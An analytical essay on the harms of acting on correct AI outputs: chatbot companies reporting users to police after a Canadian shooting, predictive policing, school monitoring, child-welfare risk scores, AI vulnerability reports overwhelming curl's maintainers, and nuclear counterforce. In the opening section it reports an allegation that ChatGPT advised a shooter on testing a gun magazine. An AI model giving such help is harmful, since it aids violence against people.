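The British Columbia government is suing OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the police would have had to find grounds to act in the summer of 2025, and their action would have had to work until the following February. Banning the shooter's ChatGPT account didn't work. She had a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

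The chats might show how strong the warning was. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, but the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Joveski also describes a Mother Jones investigation alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on testing a gun magazine. If that is true, some of the harm came from the chatbot's answers, a separate problem from what staff did about the flag.

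### The dispute over reporting users

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa after the shooting and complained that they had not offered "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change, and British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when such companies must contact the police.

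O'Leary replied that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria in the months before her letter. Staff could now refer users who had not revealed a target, a method and a time, and she said they would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if they found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before a referral.

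The extra referrals from looser criteria will include some people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but probably many more who were never going to hurt anyone. Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low standards could expose users to "police investigations or worse" and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. The same standards could spread to emails and text messages. He accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

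Geist is right that one terrible case can't show where the threshold should be, just as one patient saved by a scan can't show that everyone should have one. But he doesn't question the process, which may itself have been too strict. He would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of users they report each year, which would help both sides of the argument.

Van Dort warns that a police visit can startle people and lead to violence, but she still favours a legal duty to report. American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it, and Canadian law is similar. The European Union already requires large platforms to report suspected threats to life. Van Dort suggests that companies send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This is the most promising proposal, because the experts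 would have less reason than a company to report someone simply to avoid blame.

Canada's government chose a different response in Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the bill as sweeping legislation on social media and chatbots, with a new regulator to enforce it. Under section 51 of the Parliament of Canada's text, a chatbot would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. That section doesn't mention the police, but elsewhere the bill would require social media companies to publish how often they notify the police about users who might kill or badly injure someone.

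A crisis line is a gentler response than a police visit, but it depends on the user's cooperation, and someone determined to kill can close the chat window. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed Bill C-34 but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). By contrast, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies overcautious. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's constitutional implications, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights at stake.

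### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says these are "disrupting violent plots", but it hasn't said how many led to arrests, how many turned up nothing, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It plans to publish a safety report in early 2027. Its transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports about child safety, but not the violence referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

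A few cases have become public. The one that best supports referrals involves a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report, officers first checked that the woman was safe. She told them he had been harassing her since the breakup and showed them screenshots of threatening messages.

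Police arrested an American man after OpenAI reported that he had told ChatGPT about a plan to kill. He later pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation. He also lost his job at an investment bank and had to post $100,000 bail, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had described. The response still looks proportionate, because officers treated the chat as a reason to investigate and found a victim who had her own evidence.

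The case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer is harder to judge. OpenAI reported him for allegedly discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The police in Florida also received only the user's messages. Without the replies, an investigator can't easily tell whether the user brought up violence, the chatbot steered him towards it, or the messages were part of a story.

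Anthropic has reported users too. In September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly wrote to its chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies detained her at home without incident and that she faces a felony charge. She said she used AI like a diary. The public evidence doesn't settle whether she meant the threat. If she did, deputies may have prevented a shooting. But if she was venting in messages she thought nobody else could read, a correct flag has led to a criminal case against someone who wasn't dangerous.

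These three cases can't show how referrals usually turn out, because visits that turn up nothing rarely make the news. None of the reports mentions an injury during the visit, but preventive visits can end in a death. In a 2018 case that didn't involve AI, officers in Maryland went to Gary Willis's home early in the morning with a court order to take away his guns. A relative had requested the order under a new law meant to prevent violence. According to the police, Willis answered the door holding a gun, and an officer shot him dead after a struggle over it.

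### When police visits do more harm than good

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows why the number of people police visit matters so much. Suppose software correctly flags 10,000 users as describing violence, ten of whom would go on to attack someone. Police visit all 10,000 and stop five of the attacks, but 200 of the visits (2%) cause serious harm, such as an injury, a wrongful detention or the loss of a job.

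The visits prevent five attacks and seriously harm 200 people. They are worthwhile only if preventing one attack outweighs seriously harming 40 people. In the earlier calculation's terms, *q* is only 0.001, which overstates the benefit because half of the visits to real attackers fail.

| What changes | People contacted | Attacks prevented | People seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 5 | 200 |
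| Visits stop every attack | 10,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Only 0.02% of visits cause serious harm | 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Experts select 100 users, including 8 of the 10 attackers | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| A crisis worker phones instead, stopping 20% of attacks and harming 0.01% of users | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |

Choosing more carefully whom to visit would help far more than making the visits more effective. Even if every visit to an attacker prevented an attack, the police would harm 20 people for each attack prevented. If the experts could find eight of the ten attackers among 100 users, the police would prevent almost as many attacks and harm 2 people instead of 200. Nobody knows whether anyone can choose that well, and the dozen people who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account did not.

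Whether the visits are proportionate also depends on what counts as an attack and what counts as harm. If each of the five attacks would have been as deadly as the one in Tumbler Ridge, the visits would save 40 lives and prevent about 125 injuries. Many people would accept 200 lost jobs and nights in a cell to prevent this, but nobody would accept 200 deaths. Most violence, however, has far fewer victims than a school shooting.

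The 2% figure is a guess, but it isn't absurd. In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey for 2018, about 2% of people who had contact with the police said officers had threatened or used force against them. Most of those incidents probably did no serious harm, but most of the contacts were routine, such as traffic stops, and officers who expect to meet a killer will be more tense.

The example also omits some effects. Visits might prevent suicides or domestic abuse as well as attacks. But people who fear a visit might stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, and so lose a chance to be talked out of violence.

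In practice, OpenAI refers users much more selectively than in the example's first row. It has hundreds of millions of users and refers a few hundred of them each quarter, after several stages of review. If 2% of 200 referrals caused serious harm, four people would be seriously harmed, and preventing a single mass shooting would easily outweigh that. The case against the current number of referrals is therefore weak, but it would be stronger against a much lower threshold, because each reduction adds people who are less likely to be dangerous. A lower threshold would also give reviewers more work, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already can't keep up.

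### Chicago's list of people at risk

Police forces have used lists of risky people for longer than AI companies have reported users, so there is better evidence about the results. In 2013 the Chicago police piloted a list of 426 people whom a computer model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or attackers. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot.

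The list identified a group at unusually high risk of homicide, but it was of little use for predicting who would be killed. Three of the 426 people on it became homicide victims over the following year, almost 50 times the rate for the whole city. The other 423 did not, and the list missed more than 99% of the city's 405 homicide victims.

Police headquarters sent the names to local commanders for "preventive intervention", with little guidance about what that meant. Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that detectives may have used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If so, some of those arrested may have been guilty, which would be some benefit,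 but police would have been using a list meant to protect people to arrest them. People were not randomly assigned to the list, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

A later programme in the same city suggests that the response was a large part of the problem. READI Chicago used a risk model and referrals from outreach workers and others to find men at high risk of gun violence, then offered them an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of the programme with 2,456 men. The selection was accurate, as the control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months.

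The trial's main measure, an index of serious violence, did not improve significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but that could be due to chance after allowing for the number of outcomes tested (*p* = 0.13). Among men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79%. A job offer does little harm to a man who was never going to shoot anyone, so it makes sense even when *q* is fairly low.

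### Police visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a list much more aggressively. It scored people on their criminal records, with points for arrests and even for being a suspect. The scores probably summarized the police files fairly, but the office never showed that they predicted who would commit future crimes.

*Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that deputies had repeatedly visited the homes of almost 1,000 people over five years, often without evidence of a new crime. About one in ten were under 18. Between September 2019 and January 2020, deputies went at least 21 times to the home of a 15-year-old boy who had been caught stealing motorized bicycles. They also fined families for things like long grass and missing house numbers. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved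 or sued.

Some residents sued, and in 2024 the sheriff's office settled with four of them, paying them $105,000 and admitting that it had violated their constitutional rights. The office had credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts, but the Times found similar falls in nearby areas without such a programme.

Pasco is close to a cascade of care, except that each step gave the police a reason for the next one. A visit might turn up a minor violation that led to a fine or an arrest, which could raise the person's score. A more accurate model wouldn't have fixed this, because even someone who really was likely to steal again had no more reason to stop when deputies fined his mother over her lawn.

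### School monitoring software

Many American schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. In 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans while chatting with friends, who had been teasing her about her tan. The software, Gaggle, correctly detected words about killing people. The school called the police, who arrested her the same morning.

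Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press that officers questioned and strip-searched the girl, and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at a different school. Tennessee's strict law on threats against schools left the staff less room to use their judgement. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

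That is the reformers' view, and it seems right in this case, since any adult who read the conversation could have seen it was a joke. It also suits a company that sells the alerts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials decided that nearly two-thirds were not a problem. A company that knows some schools must pass threats to the police could reasonably have someone check the context more carefully before alerting them.

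In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 44% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said it had led police to contact at least one student. The survey doesn't show how many of those contacts were justified.

The software may also save lives, which is the main reason schools buy it. In Polk County, Florida, almost 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric assessments in hospital. Some of these students may have been about to kill themselves. Others may have been distressed children whom police took from school to a locked ward with little benefit. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer et al., 2023) found hardly any research on whether such monitoring prevents suicides. Schools therefore use a coercive response without knowing how many of these children it helps.

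### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A response can also be too weak to make a difference. Wisconsin has used a model since the early 2010s to predict which students will not graduate from high school on time. The state sends schools the predictions early enough for teachers to help those students.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to study a model that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating. The model ranked students accurately by risk. To measure the effect of labelling students high-risk, the researchers compared those just above and below the cut-off, who were otherwise almost the same. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

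Teachers got a list of names, but no money or staff to help the students on it. The students at highest risk were concentrated in certain schools and districts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could target help just as efficiently by school as by student, even if its predictions about individual students were excellent. Targeting schools would avoid labelling any child. Their argument also suggests that the state was short of help for students rather than information about them.

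The label might also do harm. The Markup's *False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023) found that almost three-quarters of the students the model expected not to graduate on time did graduate, and that false alarms were much more common for Black students than for white students. This is consistent with the finding that the rankings were accurate, because a student with a 70% chance of graduating can still be at high risk compared with her classmates. But a teacher who reads "high risk" as "will drop out" might expect less of her. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale in Wisconsin, and the possible small rise in graduation rates is some evidence against it.

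### Screening reports of child abuse

Child welfare offers the best evidence that a coercive agency can use predictions well. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a worker must decide whether to investigate. Investigating too little can leave a child with a violent parent, but investigating too much puts innocent families through a frightening process and, in the worst cases, takes children from parents who could have looked after them.

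Some American child welfare agencies now give workers a risk score based on a family's records. The score usually estimates the chance that the agency will later remove the child from home. Its accuracy is hard to judge because the agency's own decisions help determine the outcome, and a removal doesn't prove that the child was in danger.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2022) avoided that problem by measuring injuries in a randomized trial in Colorado. Teams saw a score for some reports and not for others. When they had the score, hospital treatment for children's injuries fell by about 30%. Racial disparities in families' contact with the agency also narrowed. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, and the result comes from one agency.

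The teams achieved this by doing more than investigating whoever had the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score left them freer to discuss other details of each report. Workers using a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also improved on the score by overruling it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) reports that following the score automatically would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated, while the workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

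The Allegheny study compared decisions rather than injuries, so it doesn't show whether the smaller gap made children safer. The Colorado trial did measure injuries. Its workers had three things that the deputies in Pasco County lacked: a specific decision to make, a report from someone worried about the child, and the freedom to leave a family alone.

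## Can software maintainers absorb a flood of genuine flaws?

The child protection teams in Colorado could discuss each report before deciding what to do. Many software maintainers no longer have time for that, because AI systems find security flaws faster than small teams can check and fix them. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, such as stealing data or taking over a computer. Most of the flaws that AI systems report are now real, so greater accuracy won't reduce maintainers' work much.

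### Is it worth finding security flaws?

People asked this question long before AI could find software flaws. In 2004, Rescorla considered it in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* from the position of a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else seems to know about.

If the researcher tells the company that makes the software, the company publishes a fix, and the fix tells attackers about the flaw. Many users take months to install it, and attackers break into some of their computers in the meantime. Call the cost of those break-ins *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw, which has probability *p*. Rescorla assumes the second finder is an attacker, who exploits the flaw secretly at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub> until the public learns of it and the first cost follows. Disclosure is the better choice only if

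*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Suppose the public phase does 10 units of damage and the secret phase does 2. Disclosure then does 10 units of damage and silence does an expected 12*p*, where *p* is the chance of rediscovery, so the researcher should disclose the flaw only if *p* is above 83%. This is the same rule as *qB* > *H* in the earlier calculation, since the researcher accepts a harm that is sure to happen to prevent one that may not.

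Rescorla estimated *p* from a public database of flaws. If a program contained few flaws, people would gradually find most of them and reports would decline. He couldn't rule out that reports arrived at a constant rate, which would mean there were so many flaws that two people rarely found the same one. He recommended putting less effort into finding flaws and more into fixing them, for example through automatic updates, which would reduce *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

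Seifried (2004) replied on the security mailing list Bugtraq that attackers would look for flaws whether or not it was a good idea. On the same list, Franz objected to counting all flaws equally, because one major flaw can cost as much as thousands of small ones. Rescorla had repeated his analysis for severe flaws alone and found that the number remaining fell no faster, but this finding doesn't address Franz's point about cost.

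Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested the idea on better data in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security, and used its records to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of all the old flaws.

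So a stock of flaws can shrink, at least in a carefully maintained program. In OpenBSD it shrank slowly, since half of the old flaws that people found had gone unnoticed for more than two and a half years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

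Ozment and Schechter's result supports disclosure but isn't conclusive. If 68% is also the chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret exploitation does at least about half as much damage as public exploitation. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may have come from a loss of interest.

### How AI changes the argument

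AI makes rediscovery much more likely because many people run similar tools on the same code. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, lists duplicate reports among the problems this causes. If *p* rises to 95% in the example above, the expected harm is 11.4 from silence and still 10 from disclosure, so the researcher should disclose.

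But AI also helps attackers after disclosure. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from public clues, which leaves less time to install a fix. If that doubled *C*<sub>pub</sub> to 20, the harm would be 20 from disclosure and 20.9 from silence, so disclosure would be only slightly better. Finders can sometimes warn a few people and withhold the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, but anyone can read a fix to open-source software.

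AI also makes it harder to tell whether most of a program's flaws have been found. After two AI tools had scanned curl, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025 that his team had probably made most of the easy fixes and that further scans were bringing diminishing returns. The following year, curl had more confirmed vulnerabilities than in any year before. The first tools had found all the flaws they could, and better tools found more. The same could be true of OpenBSD.

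### What happened to curl

Curl is free software that moves data over the internet. It runs on billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions, and in most online services. Stenberg (2025) reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven experienced maintainers handled its security reports, which arrived three or four times a week at the time.

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. AI chatbots later made it easy to invent vulnerabilities. Stenberg's talk describes a report about a nonexistent function, with a made-up crash and evidence. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, and curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026 to remove the incentive to submit false reports.

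The false reports mostly stopped, but within weeks a larger number of sound ones arrived. By mid-April 2026, curl was getting one every 20 hours (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). In late October, it got about ten a day for roughly a week (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI reports are now "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy.

The table shows what the reports turned out to contain. The first row comes from a tally Stenberg posted as bagder, and the others come mainly from two posts on his blog, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

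| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2025 | under 5% | not given | not given |
| 2026, before November | about 15% | 43% | about 42% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The third row is approximate because it combines a vulnerability rate from the spring with an average for ordinary bugs over most of the year. Even so, the share of reports that identify a real mistake of some kind has clearly risen.

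A valid report takes longer to handle than an invented one. Someone has to understand it, reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could exploit it, which Stenberg says takes hours to days. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

The last row of the table comes from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes receiving an automated email on 5 November reporting 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. One report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

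The scanner's accuracy depends on which claim is scored, as with the chatbot filter and the police. It was right that the code contained a mistake in 41 of 45 cases, but right that the mistake was a vulnerability in only five. By contrast, only about 15% of the 809 possible issues from the two AI tools in 2025 were real problems of any kind. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the scanner's score on that claim.

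Users had never run into most of the 41 mistakes. Thirteen days after the email, 11 were still unfixed, and Stenberg was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained this trivial.

But he would have lost something by leaving. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner had reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers brought their next release forward and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

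### How curl's maintainers coped

Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from paying customers. Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, which the reports had crowded out. He knew of no emergency that the pause had made worse, but said it was too early to be sure. No company bought a support contract to keep its access.

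In October the curl project stopped handling minor vulnerabilities in private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers hoped outsiders would share the work. But attackers can read about these flaws before users have a fix. The team still works privately on flaws of high severity or above, which have made up less than 10% of reports in recent years.

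The maintainers also considered dismissing every low-severity vulnerability, but decided against it because another organisation could still list a dismissed flaw in the public catalogue that security teams worldwide follow. The system they work in makes a finding hard to ignore, as a guideline on adrenal lumps does for a family doctor. They can still refuse to classify a flaw as a vulnerability when it could hardly ever hurt anyone, and they now do so more often.

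Some developers think maintainers should welcome the reports anyway. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, writes about GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers, where some projects ban AI-written reports. He thinks nobody can keep software secure in 2026 without AI scanning, because attackers will scan whatever the maintainers don't. He concedes that enough good reports can overwhelm volunteers, and that even a report with a fix attached adds to their review work.

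Catanzaro is right about the bans. Refusing to read about a flaw because AI found it leaves the flaw in place. But he shows only that somebody should scan the code, not who should check the results.

### Checking findings before sending them

Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them for half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes. Contrast sells security products, so it has a reason to choose a dramatic example, but half an hour is far less than curl's maintainers spend on a sound report.

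Whoever runs the scanner could check its findings before sending them to maintainers. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, tried this with its owner, Microsoft. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, which turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects, an average of 16.5 each. If there were at least 2,000 raw findings, fewer than one in twenty reached a maintainer.

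This divides the work much better than sending everything to volunteers, because large companies can hire people to check findings and curl mostly can't. Like any threshold, though, it could discard a dangerous flaw, which would then stay in the software. The maintainers would also still have to decide what to do about each of the 99 good reports.

### The parallel with overdiagnosis

Software contains many flaws that mostly do no harm. Attackers have historically exploited only about one in twenty of the vulnerabilities in public catalogues. Many of the rest are harmless because people stop using the program before anyone attacks it, much as a patient with a slow-growing tumour may die of something else. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reports no confirmed exploitation of the flaws in that release, though a careful attacker would try to avoid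 detection.

Fixing flaws can also do damage. In open-source projects, nearly 5% of security fixes have harmed the software, and 7% have failed to fix the flaw completely. Even a good fix creates work for everyone who has to install it.

A correct finding can also start a cascade. A scanner correctly identified an old copy of curl's code library, with known vulnerabilities, on a Windows computer at an American power infrastructure company. The company asked Stenberg to help replace it. He refused because another application had installed the file and would almost certainly crash if the replacement didn't match. A hurried engineer might have replaced it without checking. Stenberg advised the company to find out which program used the file and ask its makers for an update.

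The parallel fails in one important way, because a software flaw becomes more dangerous when a stranger learns about it and a thyroid tumour doesn't. In medicine, *q* depends on the tumour and the patient, but in software it also depends on who else is looking for the flaw. A flaw that was harmless for 25 years can therefore become urgent in a day.

Leaving a known flaw alone is therefore riskier than leaving a small thyroid nodule alone, and the risk grows as attackers get better AI. A fix also has a larger benefit, because it can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an operation helps at most one patient. These differences weaken the case for limiting the detection of software flaws, but they don't give maintainers more time to fix what is found.

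### When reports arrive faster than fixes

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how limited time affects the value of a finding. Suppose a team receives 20 correct reports each week and can deal with 10. After 50 weeks, 500 of the 1,000 reports are still waiting. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 describe dangerous flaws, and that the team takes reports in the order they arrive.

| What changes | Reports | Dangerous flaws reported | Dangerous flaws fixed | Reported but not fixed |
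|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A new scanner adds 1,000 reports, 10 of them dangerous | 2,000 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| The team spends a fifth of its time sorting, and 40 of the dangerous flaws are among the 400 it then deals with | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The team doubles in size | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The new scanner makes no mistakes and finds ten more dangerous flaws, but the team fixes ten fewer, because minor reports take up time it would have spent on dangerous ones. The second row assumes that the extra findings are less serious than the earlier ones, as Stenberg says new findings tend to be. If they were just as serious, the team would fix 25 dangerous flaws, the same number as before.

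Maintainers who turned away half of the reports at random would also fix 25 dangerous flaws. This may partly explain why curl's month off seemed to do so little harm. The flaws in the rejected reports would still exist, though, and the people who found them might tell others.

Sorting helps only if someone can spot the dangerous flaws quickly. Stenberg says AI is still weak at understanding what matters for security, and Anthropic's scanner labeled 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. But it rated 44 of its 45 findings low severity and the other medium, and the maintainers agreed that none was urgent. Stenberg also says researchers almost never understate how serious a flaw is. If so, a team can safely start with the reports their senders call severe, even though many will turn out to be minor.

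The team's capacity is less fixed than in the model. Curl's maintainers have largely kept up by working longer hours and neglecting other work, which they can't do forever. More money would help. OpenSSL encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and after a severe flaw in it became public in 2014, companies paid for more developers. By the end of 2016 the project was making three times as many changes a month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Stenberg has little hope of similar help for curl, whose users are accustomed to getting it free.

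### Can AI write the fixes?

An AI system that can find a flaw may also be able to repair it. AI systems already write patches (small fixes to code) and tests to check them. A reliable system could in principle repair flaws as fast as it found them, so a flood of discoveries would lead to rapid improvement in software.

So far, AI-written patches aren't reliable enough. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher whose team asked AI models to fix six severe vulnerabilities. About half of the patches failed. The team chose flaws less than two months old so that the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Six flaws is a small sample, and severe ones may be unusually hard to fix. The study began in May 2026, so newer models may do better.

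The comparison with human fixes, which seem to fail far less often, is unfair to AI because the human figures cover patches that maintainers had already accepted. Many of the AI patches would have failed a careful review.

That review takes time, which determines whether the patches help. Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a fix and *v* hours to check one from AI, and that a share *r* of the AI fixes work. When one fails, the maintainer has to write the fix anyway. The expected time with AI is

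*v* + (1 − *r*)*w*

which is less than *w* only if *r* is greater than *v*/*w*. When half of the patches work, they save time only if checking one takes less than half as long as writing one. A maintainer who skips the check may announce a fix that doesn't work, which tells attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

Curl's experience is consistent with this. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. Outside contributors have also begun sending curl many more AI-written changes, and some contributors don't seem to understand the changes they submit. In October the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

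Better patches would save curl's maintainers only part of their work, because they spend most of their time deciding whether a report matters. AI could help them much more if it made that decision well, or if the companies running the scanners made it before sending a report.

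## Could acting on correct outputs cause a catastrophe?

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to a correct AI output. The harms so far have affected a patient, a family or an overworked team like curl's. A few kinds of finding could do far more damage, because acting on them changes what governments fear from each other. The worst case involves nuclear weapons and is entirely hypothetical. Two smaller cases have actually happened. Scientists found a coronavirus variant in 2021, and AI companies announced weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

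### Accidents, misuse and structure

People often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risk. A technology can work as intended and still put competent, well-meaning people in a position where they make dangerous choices.

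The railways of 1914 are one example. The trains worked fine, but European armies relied on interlocking timetables, so they had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others disagree.

One test of a structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person behaved better. The Tennessee schoolgirl's arrest mostly fails this test, since one sensible adult might have prevented it. Korea's thyroid operations come closer to passing, because a patient whose surgeon refused to operate could have found another. Harm from correct outputs is therefore only sometimes structural, but it rarely fits the other two categories.

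Structural pressure can also stop people from acting on a correct output. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

### Finding nuclear missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A country has little reason to attack a rival that could still destroy its cities afterwards, so governments protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, or building a lot of them.

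*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that computers are weakening the first two protections. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. The authors' summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. Two current warheads aimed at the same silo would have about a 99% chance of destroying it if they failed independently.

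Accurate warheads are useless against a missile nobody can find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process what they collect much faster. AI could help by picking out launchers in the images. Its outputs might all be correct, and the danger would come from that accuracy, because it would expose the missiles to attack.

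Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival finds and destroys each one independently with probability *p*. On average, 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*<sup>100</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 turns an attack with almost no chance of destroying every launcher into one that does so more than a third of the time. Even at 0.99, at least one launcher would probably survive, and one missile can destroy a city, so no sane leader would take that risk in peacetime.

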